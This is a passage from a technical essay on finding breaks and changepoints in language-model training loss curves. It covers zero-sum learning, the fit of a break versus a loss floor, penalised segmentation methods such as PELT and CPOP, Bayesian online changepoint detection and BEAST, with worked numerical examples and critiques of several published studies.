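The paper calls the slowdown "abrupt", which fairly describes the smallest models, at least on a logarithmic axis. The word is too strong for the OLMo models, whose slope changes over a 28-fold range of steps. The loss given for the break is the value at which the two straight segments would cross, and the fitted curve passes above that point because it bends gradually. For the 472-million-parameter model, the curve at step 4,600 is about 5% above the crossing value, at 3.33 nats.

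Three of these numbers are enough to reconstruct the end of a run. For the 37-million-parameter model, the estimated final loss is

$$3.60 \times \left(\frac{5900}{262144}\right)^{0.016} = 3.39 \text{ nats}$$

and the observed loss is 3.40. This is a good summary of the curve, but it isn't a forecast, because the fit that produced the three numbers used the whole run. The agreement is also less demanding than it looks. The loss falls by only 6% after the break, so an estimate of no further improvement at all would be off by about 6%.

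Larger models generally reach the break at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. Mircea and colleagues find that most of their advantage at the break is already present by step 32, so it has little to do with the break itself.

This lasting slowdown is separate from the induction-head bump and comes later. For batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that induction heads emerge at about step 780, long before any of the breaks in the six smaller models.

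### Zero-sum learning

Mircea and colleagues explain the slowdown by what they call zero-sum learning, in which improvement on some tokens comes at the expense of others. They measure it from the change in each token's loss, Δℓ_i, between two checkpoints:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if gains and losses cancel exactly. If one token's loss falls by 0.30 nats and another's rises by 0.28, the average absolute change is 0.29 nats but the mean loss falls by only 0.01, so D is 0.97.

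The size of the change in aggregate loss is M(1 − D), where M is the average absolute change in a token's loss and D is the fraction of that change that cancels across tokens. Progress can therefore slow because tokens change less or because their changes cancel more. During deceleration, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from cancellation.

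Mircea and colleagues trace the cancellation to gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to change each token's loss. The gradients of different tokens already opposed each other strongly at the start of training, and did so most strongly around the time of the break. After the break, the gradients predicted the changes in per-token loss almost perfectly, so opposed gradients do seem to produce opposed changes. Mircea and colleagues also considered whether the loss surface was becoming more sharply curved, which would make each update overshoot for some tokens, but they found that it became flatter.

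The best evidence that the break and the rise in cancellation are linked comes from changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. In separate runs of a 144-million-parameter model, the break came at step 5,650 with the standard AdamW optimiser and at step 1,569 with the newer Muon optimiser. Cancellation also rose earlier with Muon.

The timing is otherwise rather coarse because the main measurements compare step t with step 2t, using checkpoints at powers of two. The breaks of all six models fall between the checkpoints at steps 4,096 and 8,192. D also depends on the checkpoint spacing. With closer checkpoints, cancellation is greater and rises earlier.

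Cancellation would rise even on a curve with no break. For example, if the aggregate loss follows a power law with a floor, L(t) = 3.3 + 30t^(−0.5), it improves by 0.27 nats between steps 1,024 and 2,048 but by only 0.07 between steps 16,384 and 32,768. If each token's loss changes by an average of 0.5 nats, up or down, every time the number of steps doubles, then cancellation (D) has to rise from 0.45 to 0.86. Zero-sum learning is a plausible explanation for the slowdown, but it doesn't require the slowdown to be sudden.

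### A break or a floor?

The fitted formula has a term for the floor, but Mircea and colleagues set it to zero to make the fit more stable. An unsubtracted floor can produce a bend by itself. The curve in the last example has no break, yet the size of its log-log slope falls from 0.24 at step 100 to 0.04 at step 10,000 and 0.009 at step 250,000. The 472-million-parameter model shows a drop that looks similar, from 0.23 to 0.035.

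The obvious check is to fit a power law plus a constant to the same data and see which curve does better. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this comparison. But the published parameters contain part of the answer, because a power law plus a constant is a special case of the one-break formula with the floor set to zero. Choosing Δ = −s and f = 1/s gives

$$k\,t^{-s}\left(1+(t/t_d)^{s}\right) = k\,t^{-s} + k\,t_d^{-s}$$

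and the second term is a constant. So the fitting procedure was free to choose an unbroken curve with a floor. For the example above, it should return s = 0.5, f = 2 and a "break" at step 83.

For the real models, whose early rates are between 0.17 and 0.28, a pure floor would require f to be between about 3.6 and 5.9, but the fitted values run from 0.20 to 0.76. The real curves therefore turn much more sharply than a floor would make them. They also keep a roughly constant slope through the first few thousand steps, whereas the example's slope has halved by step 1,000. Unless the fit stopped at a poor local solution (it started from a break near step 6,000 and f = 0.3), an unsubtracted floor can't be the whole explanation.

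The first segment of the fit is more doubtful than the second. Its fitted k is between 18 and 27 nats, about twice the loss of an untrained model, so a single power law can't describe the very start of training. Much of the rest of the segment is learning-rate warm-up. On a logarithmic axis, steps 20 to 2,000 take up five-sixths of the distance from step 20 to step 5,000. The kink may partly mark the end of the initial transient that Kaplan et al. and Wang et al. exclude before fitting a power law.

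OLMo-7B gives some support to this. Its break comes later than the trend across the other models would suggest, which Mircea and colleagues attribute to its warm-up of 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. The fitted break is at step 4,600, before that warm-up ended. Changing the batch size gives similar evidence. For the 144-million-parameter model, raising the batch from 0.5 million to 4 million tokens moved the break only from step 6,000 to about step 4,900, but from 3 billion to 20 billion in tokens. So the break tracks the number of updates much more closely than the number of tokens seen, as one would expect if the optimiser or its schedule caused it. Training the same model with several warm-up lengths would test the effect of warm-up directly.

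The date of the break is also less certain than its standard error suggests. The reported errors of 2% to 4%, or roughly 110 to 180 steps, are valid only if the noise is independent and the formula is correct. But the points come from a smoothed curve, so their noise is not independent, and the backward-looking average alone would make a feature appear about 9% late. The fit also typically misses the loss by about 1%, or 0.03 nats at a loss of 3. That is probably too much to be noise after so much averaging, so some of it must be error in the formula.

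A second set of runs gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Mircea and colleagues retrained the six models with a learning rate that decays along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. At the original break steps, the rate would still have been within about 0.1% of its peak, so training until then was practically unchanged. Yet the fitted breaks moved 12% to 26% earlier, from step 4,600 to step 3,653 for the 472-million-parameter model. Decay late in the run makes the second line steeper, so it meets the first one sooner. The estimated date therefore depends on the loss tens of thousands of steps later.

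A fairer test would use the raw losses after warm-up and give both the broken and the unbroken curve a free floor. One formula can include both a floor and a bend, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows by fitting loss against total computation with a constant plus two power-law terms. The unbroken curve would have no t_d, so the missing-parameter problem would return, and the p-value would have to come from simulating unbroken runs and fitting both curves to each. A close fit by the broken curve would not be enough to show a break, since Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments.

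## How are several breaks found when their number is unknown?

In segmented regression, the analyst decides in advance how many joins to fit. Goodness of fit can't settle that number, because adding a break never makes the best fit worse. Penalised segmentation therefore charges a fixed price for each changepoint. It chooses the number of changepoints m and their positions τ₁ < … < τ_m to minimise

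$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(y_{\tau_{i-1}+1},\dots,y_{\tau_i}) + \beta m$$

C is the cost of fitting one segment, β is the penalty for each changepoint, and the series runs from τ₀ = 0 to τ_{m+1} = n. For level shifts, the usual cost is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean, divided by the noise variance σ². A changepoint is included only if it lowers the summed segment costs by at least β.

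### A short series solved by hand

During a temporary spike, six readings of the gap between a logged loss and its expected curve might be 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The penalty is β = 2 ln 6, or about 3.6.

Binary segmentation, the most established search method, finds the best single changepoint, keeps it if it lowers the cost by more than β, and then repeats the search on each side. With no changepoint, the six readings have a cost of 12. The best single split, after either the second or the fourth reading, lowers the cost to 9. This reduction of 3 is less than β, so the method stops and finds no changepoints. Splitting at both places lowers the cost to zero, and adding the two penalties gives a total of 7.2, which is still below 12. Binary segmentation misses this solution because neither changepoint alone lowers the cost by more than β.

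An exact method called optimal partitioning avoids the problem. Let F(t) be the lowest penalised cost of the first t readings. Once the position s of the last changepoint is fixed, the best way to divide the readings before s doesn't depend on anything after it, so

$$F(t) = \min_{0 \le s < t}\{F(s) + C(y_{s+1},\dots,y_t) + \beta\}, \qquad F(0) = -\beta$$

The starting value cancels the penalty that the formula adds for the first segment. Each entry below is the total cost of the first t readings if the last changepoint comes after reading s, where s = 0 means no changepoint.

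| t | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 | F(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | | | | | | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.6 | | | | | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.1 | 3.6 | | | | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | | | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 7.2 | | 7.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 7.2 |

Tracing the minima backwards from t = 6 gives the changepoints. The minimum for t = 6 is at s = 4, for t = 4 at s = 2, and for t = 2 at s = 0, so the changepoints come after readings 2 and 4.

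The table has 21 entries, and a log of 100,000 steps would need about 5 billion. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a faster version called PELT (pruned exact linear time). With this cost, PELT discards a candidate s at time t if

$$F(s) + C(y_{s+1},\dots,y_t) \ge F(t)$$

This is safe because splitting a segment never raises its cost, so starting the last segment at t will be at least as good as starting it at s, whatever data come later. In the example, the candidate s = 0 gives −3.6 + 9 = 5.4 at t = 4, more than 3.6, so PELT drops it. By the last row only s = 2, 4 and 5 remain, and the answer is the same.

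PELT's running time grows in proportion to the length of the series only if the number of changepoints does too. Killick and colleagues point out that the number of changepoints may not grow this way when someone samples a fixed period more often, such as by logging one training run more frequently. In the worst case, PELT is as slow as optimal partitioning.

An exact search matters most when there are many changes. On hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic, PELT found 17 changes in volatility, while binary segmentation found six, none of them between 2008 and 2012. In simulations with only two changes, the difference in accuracy between the methods was negligible. Binary segmentation may therefore be good enough for a loss curve with one or two lasting level shifts, but it can fail when there is a short spike, as in the example with six readings.

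### Why a falling loss becomes a staircase

As the first section noted, a search for flat segments keeps splitting a smoothly falling loss. How often it splits depends on the slope, the noise and the penalty. On a curve with slope g, a flat segment of ℓ steps adds about g²ℓ³/12σ² to the cost through misfit alone. Longer segments fit worse and shorter ones incur more penalties. The best compromise is

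$$\ell = \left(\frac{6\beta\sigma^2}{g^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The invented run has no real breaks between steps 1,600 and 6,400, and its noise is again 0.02 nats. With β = 2 ln 4,800, or about 17, the best segment length grows from about 120 steps at the start of this stretch to about 470 at the end. The optimal segmentation therefore has about 18 changepoints, all of them false. Each comes about 8% later in training than the one before, and someone could easily mistake this regular pattern for stages of learning.

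Halving the noise makes this worse, raising the number of false changepoints to about 29. Raising the penalty helps very slowly, because halving the number of segments takes eight times the penalty. Removing every false changepoint would take a penalty of about 39,000. That penalty would also remove a real level shift of 0.05 nats in the middle of an otherwise flat series of the same length, because marking the shift improves the fit by only 7,500.

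*Detecting changes in slope with an $L_0$ penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) shows the same effect in measurements of a rotating bacterium. A model with flat segments splits periods of steady rotation into a series of short stationary ones.

### Segments that can slope

Their remedy is to use the joined lines of segmented regression, so that a steady fall needs only one segment. This rules out the ordinary recursion, because neighbouring segments now share the value of the curve at the join, and the best fit before the join depends on the data after it. Their algorithm, CPOP, therefore keeps track of that value as well. If F_t(φ) is the lowest cost of the first t readings when the fitted curve ends at height φ, then

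$$F_t(\varphi) = \min_{s,\,\varphi'}\{F_s(\varphi') + C(y_{s+1},\dots,y_t;\,\varphi',\varphi) + \beta\}$$

C measures how poorly a straight line from height φ′ at s to height φ at t fits the data between them. Each F_t is now a function of φ. CPOP stores it as the minimum of a set of quadratic curves and discards any curve that can never be the lowest.

Simpler methods do badly. Binary segmentation can fail even without noise, because the best-fitting single kink in a curve with several kinks often lies midway between two real ones. Taking differences between neighbouring readings turns a kink into a level shift, but the shift is much smaller than the noise. For the kink in the invented run, the shift would be 0.00004 nats and the noise in each difference 0.028 nats. Trend filtering penalises the total size of the slope changes rather than their number, so it tends to fit several small kinks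 in place of one large one. In one set of simulations by Maidstone and colleagues, it found 16 to 29 kinks on average when there were seven.

Sloping segments don't remove the staircase problem entirely, because an ordinary loss curve bends. How much it bends depends on the axes, so the choice of axes matters as well as the choice of cost function. On the same stretch of the invented run, the best piecewise-linear fit still has three false kinks when loss is plotted against steps, but none on log-log axes with the correct floor subtracted.

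On log-log axes, steps are no longer evenly spaced and the noise is no longer constant, because noise of σ in the loss becomes roughly σ/(L − E) in log(L − E). In the invented run, it doubles from 0.04 at step 1,600 to 0.08 at step 6,400. Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, describe software that allows for uneven spacing and varying noise. They applied it to a decaying spectrum from an ocean model, also on log-log axes. Assuming constant noise led to overfitting in the noisier early part, so they estimated from the residuals how the noise varied and fitted the curve again.

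CPOP's running time grows roughly as n^2.5 when the number of kinks is fixed, so a full training log may be too long for it. Fearnhead and Grose suggest first allowing kinks only on a coarse grid, then searching more finely around those found. On 6,400 points, this was 10 to 100 times faster, found the same number of kinks, and placed each within two points of its original location.

### How the penalty sets the number of breaks

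A common choice is β = 2 ln n, or 2σ² ln n if the cost isn't divided by the noise variance. For 10,000 readings, 2 ln n is 18.4. This choice assumes independent Gaussian noise and a good estimate of σ. The overall spread of a falling loss curve is much larger than σ, so Maidstone and colleagues estimate σ from second differences, y_{t+1} − 2y_t + y_{t−1}. These differences remove a straight trend and have a variance of 6σ².

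Smoothing the loss curve makes the default penalty too small. A 20-step moving average cuts the visible variance by a factor of 20, but the mean of a long stretch is about as uncertain as before. A penalty based on the smoothed curve's variance is therefore about 20 times too small.

Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, avoid relying on a single value by finding the best segmentation for every penalty in a range. If Q_m is the lowest unpenalised cost with m changepoints, then solutions with m₀ and m₁ changepoints, where m₀ > m₁, have the same total cost at

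$$\beta = \frac{Q_{m_1} - Q_{m_0}}{m_0 - m_1}$$

The algorithm uses this formula to choose which penalties to try next, so it doesn't have to search a fine grid. For the six readings above, Q₀ = 12, Q₁ = 9 and Q₂ = 0. Two changepoints are best for any penalty β below 6, and zero for any β above 6. One changepoint is never best, because it beats zero only if β is below 3 and beats two only if β is above 9.

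An analyst who believes the noise in a loss curve is between 0.015 and 0.03 nats should vary the penalty by a factor of four and report which breaks remain throughout. The analyst can also plot the residual cost against the number of breaks and look for an elbow, since real breaks should lower the cost more than false ones. Fearnhead and Grose used such a plot to recover the correct number of kinks, ten, from simulated data with correlated noise. Neither check protects against a bad baseline, and one of the false changepoints in the staircase would remain even after a two-thousandfold increase in the penalty.

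### Two studies of saved checkpoints

Two papers from 2026 apply these methods to series measured at saved checkpoints. Neither series is the aggregate loss.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes available from one layer of a model to the next. At each layer, a simple classifier called a probe predicts a property such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The index is the steepness of the curve of probe accuracy against layer. Rahbar computed it at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and ran PELT on the results, requiring at least three checkpoints per segment. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a break at step 256, where the mean index rose from 39.6 to 66.0. It found none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

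The rise in the smaller model depends on one checkpoint. The index peaks near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar calls a likely artefact of the curve fitting. The other nine checkpoints from step 256 onwards average about 40, the same as before the break. From step 4,000 the index mostly stays between 10 and 30, lower than at the start.

The lack of a break in the larger model is also hard to interpret. Its index reaches values between 100 and 291 at steps 128 to 1,000, then stays near zero from step 4,000. With a squared-error cost, splitting that series at step 4,000 would reduce the cost several times as much as splitting the smaller model's series at step 256. The different results may therefore come from how the cost or penalty was scaled, and the paper specifies neither.

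The spacing of the checkpoints adds to the uncertainty. Most are at roughly twice the step of the one before, but PELT weights them all equally. Nine of the 19 cover steps 0 to 128, less than 0.1% of training. Because of the three-checkpoint minimum, PELT also could not fit a separate segment to a change after step 32,000, in the last 78% of training.

A break "at step 256" means that the index changed somewhere between steps 128 and 256. Rahbar places this change well before induction heads form, using a figure of about step 2,000 from Olsson and colleagues' models. But Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form at about step 390 in Pythia, before the next checkpoint at step 512. These data therefore can't establish a long gap between the two events.

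Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 categories of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. Their series is the gap in log-perplexity between the two kinds of sentence, essentially a difference in average loss per token. In 24 categories the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. To find when the two kinds separated, they used a CUSUM (cumulative sum) method and the software library ruptures, with a cost function sensitive to any change in distribution.

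The two methods often disagree by thousands of steps in a run of 30,800. For sentences with causative verbs, CUSUM puts the changepoint at step 30,000 and ruptures puts it at 8,200. For one type of *wh*-question, CUSUM puts it at 350 and ruptures at 9,750. In the nine categories where the model began with the wrong preference and later corrected it, the average changepoint is step 20,367 with CUSUM and 6,994 with ruptures. The claim that grammatical structure is mostly in place by about step 6,000 therefore depends partly on the choice of method.

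The paper's version of CUSUM picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the mean gap before it and the mean gap after it. It doesn't allow for the greater uncertainty of a mean based on few checkpoints, so noise makes it more likely to pick dates near either end. Dense early sampling also makes early dates more likely if the gap changes fastest at the start. For about a quarter of the categories in the paper's main table of dates, CUSUM chose step 350, the second checkpoint. In the same table, ruptures gives only five dates for more than 40 categories. This may be because the model learned many kinds of grammar at the same few moments, or because the search considered only a few checkpoints as possible breaks.

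## How does Bayesian online changepoint detection follow a loss during training?

The searches in the last two sections start from a finished curve. An engineer who wants to save an extra checkpoint while the loss curve's behavior is changing needs to detect the change during training. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm for this that tracks the run length, the number of readings since the last changepoint. After each reading, the algorithm assigns a probability to every possible run length.

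### The recursion

The run length r_t either grows by one or falls to zero at each new reading. The hazard is the prior probability that it falls to zero. Adams and MacKay derive the hazard at run length τ from an assumed distribution of the gaps between changepoints, as the probability that a gap ends at τ given that it has lasted that long. If the gaps have a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is a constant, h = 1/λ. Their examples all use a constant hazard. One example uses λ = 250 for a series of 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the mean measurement shifts from one layer of rock to the next.

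The algorithm works with the joint probability of the run length and all the readings so far, y_{1:t}. Summing over the run length one step earlier gives

$$P(r_t, y_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid r_{t-1}, y_{1:t-1})\,P(r_{t-1}, y_{1:t-1})$$

The last factor is the result of the previous step. The middle factor is the predictive probability of the new reading, written π_t(r) below. It depends only on the r readings in the current run, because the model treats the parameters of different segments as independent. The first factor is h for a reset, 1 − h for growth and zero for anything else, so the sum reduces to two rules:

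$$\text{growth:}\quad P(r_t = r+1, y_{1:t}) = (1-h)\,\pi_t(r)\,P(r_{t-1}=r, y_{1:t-1})$$

$$\text{reset:}\quad P(r_t = 0, y_{1:t}) = h\sum_r \pi_t(r)\,P(r_{t-1}=r, y_{1:t-1})$$

Dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the readings are 0, 0, 3 and 3, in units of the noise standard deviation, and each segment's mean comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. After a run of r readings that add up to S, the predictive distribution for the next reading is normal with mean S/(r + ¼) and variance 1 + 1/(r + ¼). The hazard in this example is 0.1, which is far too high for a loss curve but keeps the numbers readable.

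After the first two readings, the probabilities of run lengths 0, 1 and 2 are 0.100, 0.056 and 0.844. Then the first 3 arrives:

| Run length before the reading | Probability | Predictive density of a 3 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.0073 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.015 | 0.0124 |

The products add up to 0.0211. The growth rule multiplies each product by 0.9, and the reset rule multiplies their sum by 0.1. After division by 0.0211, run lengths 0 to 3 have probabilities 0.10, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.53. "No change so far" is still the best explanation, but another 3 reverses that:

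| After reading | Value | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | | | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | | |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.53 | |
| 4 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The most probable run length is now 2, which puts the changepoint between the second and third readings.

With a constant hazard h, the column for r = 0 always shows P(r_t = 0) = h. In this version of the algorithm, a run length of zero means that the next reading will start a new segment, and no reading so far can be evidence for that. An alarm therefore has to be based on run lengths that are short but not zero.

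Lin, Mengaldo and Maulik (2023), in *Online data-driven changepoint detection for high-dimensional dynamical systems*, list three rules for dating a changepoint. The first reports a changepoint k steps ago when the probability of run length k passes a threshold, and the second takes the most probable run length. The third tracks the most probable set of changepoints over the whole series, and they preferred it for its robustness. For a loss curve, it is also sensible to add up the probabilities of all run lengths below, say, 200, because after a small shift several neighbouring dates are about equally plausible and none may pass a threshold alone.

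### Applying it to a falling loss

With a constant mean in each segment, the recursion has the same staircase problem as penalised segmentation. The hazard h acts as the penalty, because starting a new segment lowers the log-probability by about ln(1/h). This corresponds to β = 2 ln(1/h) on the scale of the previous section, so a hazard of 1/10,000 matches the usual penalty for 10,000 readings. We should therefore expect roughly 18 false changepoints between steps 1,600 and 6,400 of the invented run, the number that the penalised search found.

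One remedy is to fit a trend to the earlier readings and run the detector on the residuals, but the trend must then stay accurate when extrapolated. In the invented run, the tangent line from step 2,500 is 0.005 nats too low at step 3,000 and 0.018 nats too low by step 3,500, nearly one standard deviation of the assumed noise. The detector will have reported a change well before step 3,500. A power law with a floor curves in the right direction, but its floor is still uncertain during the run. Refitting the trend every few steps avoids large extrapolation errors, but the new fit may include part of a real change before the detector can report it.

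The other remedy is to fit a regression inside each segment, so that every possible run length has its own intercept and slope. *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection* (2018) extends the recursion to several candidate models per segment and treats the original algorithm as the case with one candidate. The candidates could be a flat line, a sloping line and a curve. However, more flexible segments take longer to learn, and a new slope can absorb a small shift. Because the segments are independent, their lines don't have to meet, so after a kink the algorithm has to relearn the level even though only the slope changed.

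### The noise prior and pruning

The example treated the noise level as known. Normally each run has to estimate it too. The standard choice of prior, a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, is equivalent to having already seen ν readings with a noise variance of s₀². After n real readings, the estimated variance is roughly

$$\hat s^2 = \frac{\nu s_0^2 + \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}{\nu + n}$$

Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the noise turns the normal prediction into a Student-t distribution with ν + n degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

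Early in a run, the predictive distribution has heavy tails, so an outlier lowers the run's probability less. Under a normal distribution, a reading five standard deviations from the centre lowers the run's log-probability by 12.5 nats more than a reading at the centre would. This exceeds the 9.2-nat penalty for starting a new segment when the hazard is 1/10,000. Under a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, the drop is only 6.9 nats. With 1,000 degrees of freedom it is 12.4, because by then the noise level is well known and the distribution is almost normal. One very hard batch late in a long run can therefore still trigger a false alarm. Anyone who expects such batches throughout training needs a noise model whose tails stay heavy.

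The algorithm also must store and update a run length for every reading so far, so over a whole training run it does about as many calculations as optimal partitioning. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths in the tail of the distribution once their total probability is below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. The average number of calculations per reading is then proportional to the expected run length.

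A pruning threshold of 10⁻⁴ is risky for a loss curve. With a hazard of 1/10,000, every new segment starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the first few readings can lower it further if they happen to fit the new segment poorly. An implementation that drops any run length below the threshold, rather than only long ones, can therefore discard the correct run length before evidence for it accumulates. The threshold should be far smaller than the hazard.

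### How long before an alarm?

A rough formula for the detection delay follows from comparing the old segment with a new one that starts at the true changepoint. The new segment begins with odds of about h. If the mean has shifted by d and the noise has standard deviation s, each reading after the shift adds d²/2s² on average to the log-odds in favour of the new segment. The odds are even after n readings, where

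$$n\,\frac{d^2}{2s^2} = \ln\frac{1}{h} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)\frac{2s^2}{d^2}$$

With h = 1/10,000, the delay is about 18 steps for a shift of one s, and about 166 steps for a third of s. The delay depends much less on the hazard than on the size of the shift. Raising h tenfold shortens the delay by only a quarter, so raising it around the step where the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts induction heads speeds up detection only modestly.

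The actual delay can be longer or shorter than this formula gives. Even odds may not be enough for an alarm, and requiring 99% confidence adds another 4.6 nats, which makes both delays about 50% longer. The formula also treats the new mean as known, but the detector has to learn it. If the prior for a segment's mean has a standard deviation of 10s, learning the mean reduces the evidence by about 4.4 nats by the 166th reading, which adds some 80 steps to the delay for the smaller shift. Adding up the probabilities of neighbouring dates shortens the delay.

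The old mean is uncertain too. If only m readings came before the shift, the evidence after n more is multiplied by m/(m + n), so it can never exceed what m readings would give if the old mean were known. A shift of a third of s within 166 steps of the previous changepoint is therefore undetectable on average, however many readings follow.

The delay also varies a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9 steps for the larger shift and 77 for the smaller one. All of these figures assume independent noise. If the noise is correlated, the calculated evidence builds up faster than it should.

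Gradual changes take longer to detect than sudden ones of the same total size. Suppose the mean moves in a straight line from its old value to a new one over W steps. The early readings hardly differ from the old mean, so the constant-mean segment that fits best leaves out the first third of the readings since the change began. Using that segment in the same calculation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{27\,W^2 s^2 \ln(1/h)}{4\,d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

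as long as the alarm comes before the movement ends. For the bump in the invented run, 0.05 nats over 200 steps with noise of 0.02, the delay is about 74 steps. A sudden shift of 0.05 nats would take 3. The alarm would also date the change about 25 steps too late.

The induction-head bump may be larger but slower. If it amounts to 0.15 nats over 2,000 steps, as estimated earlier, the detection delay at this noise level is about 160 steps, which still leaves time to save many checkpoints during the transition. But the mean keeps moving after the alarm, and the staircase formula gives a best segment length of about 200 steps. A constant-mean detector would therefore report this one bump as about ten changepoints, so the number of alarms would be a poor measure of the number of events in the network.

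### Bayesian detection on a live network

There seems to be no published use of Bayesian changepoint detection on the aggregate loss of a pretraining run. Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) came closest in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, where they wanted to detect changes in the data. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks without telling the algorithm when the task changed. As a baseline, they ran a Bayesian detector on the network's average score for each new batch, computed before training on that batch. For a classifier, this score was the average logarithm of the loss, so the series was close to a training loss curve.

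The detector used a hazard of 1/500. It reported a changepoint when the estimated probability of a changepoint passed a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.6, then waited at least 100 steps before reporting another. Without the wait, it often raised several false alarms around the same detection. In the recursion above, the probability of r = 0 would stay at 0.002 and never reach those cutoffs, so Titsias and colleagues presumably used a variant that counts the newest reading as part of the new run.

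Each method's score was the number of correct detections divided by the number of distinct changepoints, true or reported. A detection was correct if it fell within five steps of a true changepoint. On the easiest task series, five pairs of handwritten digits, the Bayesian detector scored between 0.38 and 0.71 with batches of 10 images, depending on the cutoff, and between 0.95 and 1.00 with batches of 100. When each new task replaced just one of five image classes, it scored 0.02 to 0.07 with the small batches and 0.86 to 0.96 with the large ones. The higher scores with larger batches fit the delay formula, in which delay is proportional to the noise variance. Ten times as many images per batch should cut both the variance and the delay about tenfold.

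Their own method did better on that hardest series, scoring 0.24 with the small batches and 0.98 with the large ones. It saves a copy of the network and uses the frozen copy to score later batches. As long as the data come from one task, those scores have a constant distribution, whereas the scores of a network in training drift as it learns. Using a frozen copy removes the decay problem, but it can't reveal a structural change in the network being trained, because the copy doesn't change. For pretraining it would be more useful as a control. If the frozen copy's loss jumps at the same step as the live loss, the cause is probably in the data.

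The noise prior in this study would not suit a language model's loss. It is equivalent to ν = 0.2 prior readings with a variance of 10, which is 25,000 times the variance of noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Although the prior counts as only a fifth of a reading, the estimated noise would still be 0.049 nats after 1,000 readings, and the delay in detecting a given shift would be about six times too long.

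### BEAST and the finished curve

Once the run is over, a Bayesian analysis can use the data on both sides of each candidate changepoint. BEAST (Bayesian Estimator for Abrupt changes in Seasonality and Trends) randomly samples thousands of possible segmentations, in proportion to how well each explains the data given the prior. It returns the probability of each number of changepoints, the probability of a changepoint at each time, and a trend averaged over the sampled segmentations. An analyst can therefore see when, for example, one break and two breaks are about equally likely, whereas a penalised search gives a single answer.

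The Rbeast manual, *Bayesian changepoint detection and time series decomposition*, describes several defaults that matter for a loss curve. The software includes a periodic component unless the user turns it off. It allows up to ten changepoints in the trend and fits each segment with a flat or sloping line, so a loss curve's ordinary flattening can produce false breaks. The main function is designed for evenly spaced readings. A version for unevenly spaced readings first aggregates them onto a regular grid, which could blur the early part of a log-log curve.

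BEAST also outputs a list of likely changepoints, taken from the highest peaks in the probability curve, and the manual warns that many of them are bound to be false positives. It adds that a tall peak isn't necessarily better evidence than a broad one. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.21, 0.2 and 0.1 at five neighbouring times add up to 0.81, which is stronger evidence of a change somewhere in that window than a probability of 0.5 at a single time.

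Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied BEAST to a language model's responses rather than its training. They asked whether a single token can change GPT-3.5's final answer. At each token of a response, they generated many alternative continuations and recorded how often each final answer came up. They then ran BEAST on the distance between this distribution and the one at the start of the response. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, when the model named Mia Sara. After that, nearly all the continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer.

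BEAST found at least one changepoint in 63% of the responses for a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% for a set of exam questions, and none for a simple coin-flipping task. Bigelow and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use changepoint detection to analyse how neural networks learn, either within a context or in their weights. The earlier study by Titsias and colleagues used the network to find changes in the data. But Bigelow and colleagues analysed the course of a single response by a model whose weights were fixed.

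Their main practical difficulty was that when a series was nearly flat, BEAST rescaled it and then marked tiny movements as changepoints. They fixed this by adjusting the noise prior by hand and adding random noise with a variance of 0.03. The late part of a loss curve is also nearly flat, so the same false positives are likely there. Adding the same noise to a loss curve would do serious damage, because its standard deviation is 0.17 nats, more than three times the size of the invented run's level shift. A prior based on the measured noise in the loss would be safer.

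### Hidden Markov models of training

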